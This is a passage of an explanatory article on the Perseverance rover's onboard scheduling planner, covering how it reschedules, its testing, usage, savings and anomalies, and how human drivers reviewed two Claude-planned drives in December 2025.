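The second form keeps activities in order without letting one failure cancel every activity after it. Parjan and Gaines describe a test in which they forced one activity to fail. The activity that needed it to succeed dropped out of the schedule, but the next two still ran. The rover's drivers combine the forms, so a drive may need one activity to have succeeded and another only to have finished.

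Someone has to choose the right form of dependency during a planning shift. A TAP using MAPGEN could see on screen how a constraint changed the plan, but on Perseverance, a dependency's effect may not appear until something fails on Mars.

### When the rover changes its schedule

Gaines describes two programs that share the work. The scheduler uses the same method as Copilot, placing activities in order of priority without backtracking. The plan controller runs about once a second and makes small changes to the schedule without generating a new one. If the rover is idle and the next activity is allowed to start, the controller pulls it forward. If an activity can't start on time, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller pushes it back. If the delay gets too long, the controller rejects the activity, and the scheduler looks for another place for it.

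The scheduler runs again after larger changes, such as the start of a new plan, the rover waking up, an activity failing or being rejected, or an activity ending much earlier or later than expected. It also runs about once an hour while the rover is awake. It averages about 16 runs a sol, but Reich and Chien, in another talk in JPL's series, report as few as 5 and as many as 55.

A run of the scheduler takes six seconds on average, well under the 60 the designers allowed. This is partly because a plan can hold 100 activities, but the scheduler considers only a limited number in order of priority, adding more as the rover finishes earlier ones. The scheduler cannot set a new activity to start during a short period after each run begins, because the start time could pass before the calculation ended.

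The scheduler shares a 133 MHz processor with about 90 other tasks, including the navigation program that steers the rover around obstacles. The developers gave the scheduler priority over navigation, so rescheduling can delay a drive. They accepted this because the plan controller handles most small changes, which makes full scheduler runs infrequent.

### Limits that operators set

Operators set a minimum battery charge for the whole plan and a charge that the rover must have when the next plan takes over. They can also set a maximum. According to Waldram, the battery must not fall below 40 per cent. The predicted charge limits how much time planners can give a drive, but the rover often has more charge than predicted. Planners can therefore allow a longer drive and include a check in its commands that stops it if the charge gets too low.

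Each activity can also have a cutoff time, at which the rover stops it and runs a short clean-up sequence. Operators use cutoffs to protect time for the most important activities. For example, suppose a drive has to start by 13:30, the pictures before it have no strict end, and cleaning up after them takes five minutes. If the pictures overran, the rover could keep delaying the drive until it was too late to start. A 13:25 cutoff for the pictures lets the drive start on time, at the expense of some pictures.

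The master sequence protected the drive more crudely, by reserving a margin whether or not the pictures needed it. The new method uses the margin only when an activity runs long, but someone has to notice which activity needs protecting. Planners select the protection as an option in COCPIT.

The onboard planner also has limits that operators do not set. It cannot change the communication passes, and the rover checks every request to sleep against them. It can run only sequences that people have sent. The fault monitors that guard against mistakes in human commands also run beneath it, watching power, temperature and battery charge. A bad schedule could easily waste a sol, but it would have to get past these protections to damage the rover.

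Some equipment does not suit flexible timing. Switching one heater on and off puts extra load on the small arm that handles rock samples, so engineers had to keep the rover awake across several activities when it would otherwise have napped.

### Testing and introducing it

The mission originally planned to start using the planner 90 days after landing, but didn't do so until more than two and a half years after landing. According to the timeline in Elyse Moffi's overview talk (2024), JPL paused the work in April 2020, ten months before the landing, and resumed it in May 2022, although some testing of the flight software began in late 2021.

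The delay helped the testers because Perseverance had by then worked on Mars for about 500 sols. They could convert real plans to the new format and simulate them with measured temperatures and durations. With real data available, they dropped the formal tests they had intended to run on large numbers of randomly varied sols, though Reich and Chien say such tests would have been critical if the planner had gone into use at landing.

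No set of tests could cover every way a sol might go. The testers mostly checked one ability at a time, such as merging the heating for two activities or waking the rover for a communication pass. Parjan and Gaines count 154 requirements, 32 groups of tests and 57 anomalies for the first release. Engineers either fixed the software or worked around the problem, for example with a new flight rule. Several of the most serious anomalies involved heating, which is the most complicated part of the planner.

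JPL also ran whole plans on a near-identical rover on Earth, including a drive in November 2022. Then came three trials on Mars between May and July 2023:

1. The planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved nothing.
2. It put the rover to sleep, woke it, heated some mechanisms and worked around communication passes, again with dummy activities.
3. It controlled the rover for a whole sol of real work.

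In August, the operations team rehearsed the full process with the rover on Earth, partly on days off because Perseverance was still working. Waldram lists every objective as met except heating that continues from one plan into the next, which was only partly successful.

In the first version in daily use, activities could lengthen, shorten and shift, but they kept their order. This saved energy, but the rover left much of the saved energy unused, so the team then made loosening the restrictions its main priority. The second version let the rover reorder activities, extend drives and do optional activities. The mission had all the features it wanted by May 2024.

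A third version was supposed to let activities pause during a communication pass and resume afterwards, and early plans tied the five-hour planning shift to this version. The mission decided not to use the pausing feature because its benefit did not justify the work of testing it and adapting operations. That may be one reason planning still takes longer than five hours.

### How much of the time it is in control

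In the 2025 version of *Trusted AI on Mars*, Steve Chien of JPL reports that the planner had executed 384 plans by 25 September 2025. They covered 656 sols, roughly 93 per cent of the 700 or so since its first use. The mission went back to master sequences in November 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars, and that period accounts for about half of the rest. The mission also uses master sequences for rover software updates and for recovery after a serious fault.

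The mission used the planner on difficult sols as well as easy ones. Hazelrig and colleagues recall people saying that the mission would never use it to collect rock samples because that was too complex and risky, but the first attempt came about a week after the planner went into service. On sol 1215, in the middle of a three-sol plan, the rover collected the Sapphire Canyon sample, which NASA says contains possible signs of ancient life. The mission trusted the planner with this sample, though the rover would presumably have collected it under a master sequence too.

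### What it saved

The clearest example comes from two failed sampling attempts, on sols 942 and 947. A master sequence would have kept the rover awake for the rest of the planned work. The onboard planner switched the rover off after each failure, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 per cent of the battery's charge. The team could try again on the next sol instead of spending a sol recharging.

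Moffi and Gaines also report nearly 800 metres of extra driving in about the first year. Most drives gained tens of metres, and the largest gain was 75 metres. By January 2025 the rover had driven about 13 kilometres under the planner, so the extra distance is around 6 per cent of the total. One drive went 70 metres further than predicted, which brought the rover to its parking place early and freed a sol for other work.

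The third gain comes from optional activities. In what Chien calls an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the other activities. This rate suggests that the predictions on Earth are still too pessimistic, and Hazelrig and colleagues say so. Planners mark activities as optional partly because the ground model then leaves out the energy they use, and the rover usually has room for them.

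The planner's effect on the quality of measurements is less clear. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, works best within a certain range of temperatures, and conservative heating often made it too warm. The planner can start the heating later or the measurement sooner, and Gaines reports better spectra. But Waldram lists SHERLOC as an instrument that tolerates flexible heating poorly, because its range of safe temperatures is narrow. Both can be true if flexible heating helps on a typical sol but needs tight limits on others. Neither talk quantifies the improvement.

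During the first weeks, about 20 per cent of the energy saved was wasted because the battery was already close to full. The planner can keep the rover awake to avoid overcharging, but that uses more energy than getting rid of the surplus as heat. Adding optional activities helps use the surplus, and running the battery lower leaves more room to store it.

All these figures come from the team that built the planner, and most compare what happened with what people on Earth had predicted. That comparison is reasonable for the drives, since a drive under a master sequence would have stopped at its planned time. It is weaker for energy, because a more pessimistic prediction makes the saving look larger, and a better prediction on Earth would have recovered some of it without an onboard planner. Before the landing, JPL estimated that the planner would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols,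 but the talks include no measured figure to compare with this estimate.

### When it went wrong

From October 2023 to early 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports. Waldram attributes 25 of them to the new system, counting anything that differed from the old way of working. Staff caught most of the problems on Earth. Six reports concerned failed activities, and flaws in the heating data prepared on Earth caused more than half of those.

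According to Gaines, two faults that involved the flight software caused the mission to lose activities. In one, the rover failed to schedule an activity, though the software was only part of the cause. In the other, it rejected a whole plan file that had arrived by an unusual route, through an orbiter. Neither led the team to return to master sequences. Before the new system went into use, the team had been ready to do so if heating "even so much as looks at us weirdly", according to a slide by Hazelrig and colleagues. Heating caused the largest share of the failures, but the team kept using the new system, which suggests that people found the benefits worth the trouble.

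### What people review now

Under a master sequence, the rover tried to follow the approved timeline. With the onboard planner, the team approves a set of constraints, and the rover could carry out any schedule that meets them. Reviewers look at a simulation of the most likely sol and at the constraints, including which activities can be reordered and which have a cutoff time.

They also keep the number of possible outcomes small. The team has no time to plan for very different versions of a sol, so it never lets the rover choose between driving and drilling. The rover may change the timing of a drive, shorten it or not make it at all, but its instruments cannot do work that nobody expected. This makes a single simulation more informative.

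Besides relying on predictions, the simulation reschedules at different moments from the rover, because simulated activities take different lengths of time from real ones. Reviewers can trust it to show that a plan works and the rough order of activities, but not their exact times.

Staff now do more of the checking after the rover has run its schedule. When data arrives, they use a dashboard that shows how the schedule changed during the sol and the reasons the planner recorded. If something looks strange, an engineer can rerun the scheduling code from the rover's conditions at that moment and follow its steps. MAPGEN's users never had a tool like this for finding out why an activity had failed to fit. Because the analysis comes after the sol has passed, it mostly helps staff set better constraints for the next one.

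### A language model plans two drives

The onboard planner decides when a drive begins and how much time it can have, but the rover's drivers choose the route. They study images and slopes and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav software can steer around obstacles, but it can assess only the ground near the rover.

In December 2025, JPL tried giving the drivers' part of the work to an AI model. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (JPL, 2026) describes two drives, on 8 and 10 December, for which Anthropic's Claude, a vision-language model (an AI that takes in both images and text), chose the waypoints. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

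Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives more detail about the method, though the company has an interest in the result. JPL's engineers first gave Claude information gathered over years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

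Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through JPL's virtual copy of the rover, which models more than 500,000 variables, to predict the rover's position and look for hazards. The drivers also reviewed the route and, according to Anthropic, needed to make only minor changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly than the images Claude had used, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely.

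JPL and Anthropic don't quite agree on what data the model had. JPL says it used the same imagery and data that human planners use, while Anthropic says it had not seen the ground-level pictures. JPL also says the route was made without input from human route planners, which fits the first draft but not the version the rover received if drivers had adjusted it. The difference matters for judging the model because sand is a serious danger to rovers, as when Spirit got permanently stuck in soft ground in 2009.

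The drives show that the model could produce a route good enough for experts to approve after small corrections. Two drives are a small sample, and they do not show how the model would perform on more difficult terrain. The drivers' changes, the simulation and any steering the rover did itself also contributed to its safe arrival.

Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect this method to halve the time spent on route planning. It gives no timings for the two drives and does not say how long the engineers took to prepare the information for the model. That preparation might be needed only once, in which case a fair test would measure the time drivers spend on a later route, such as the twentieth, including checking it. Checking can take longer when drivers haven't drawn the route themselves, because they have to work out why it goes where it does.
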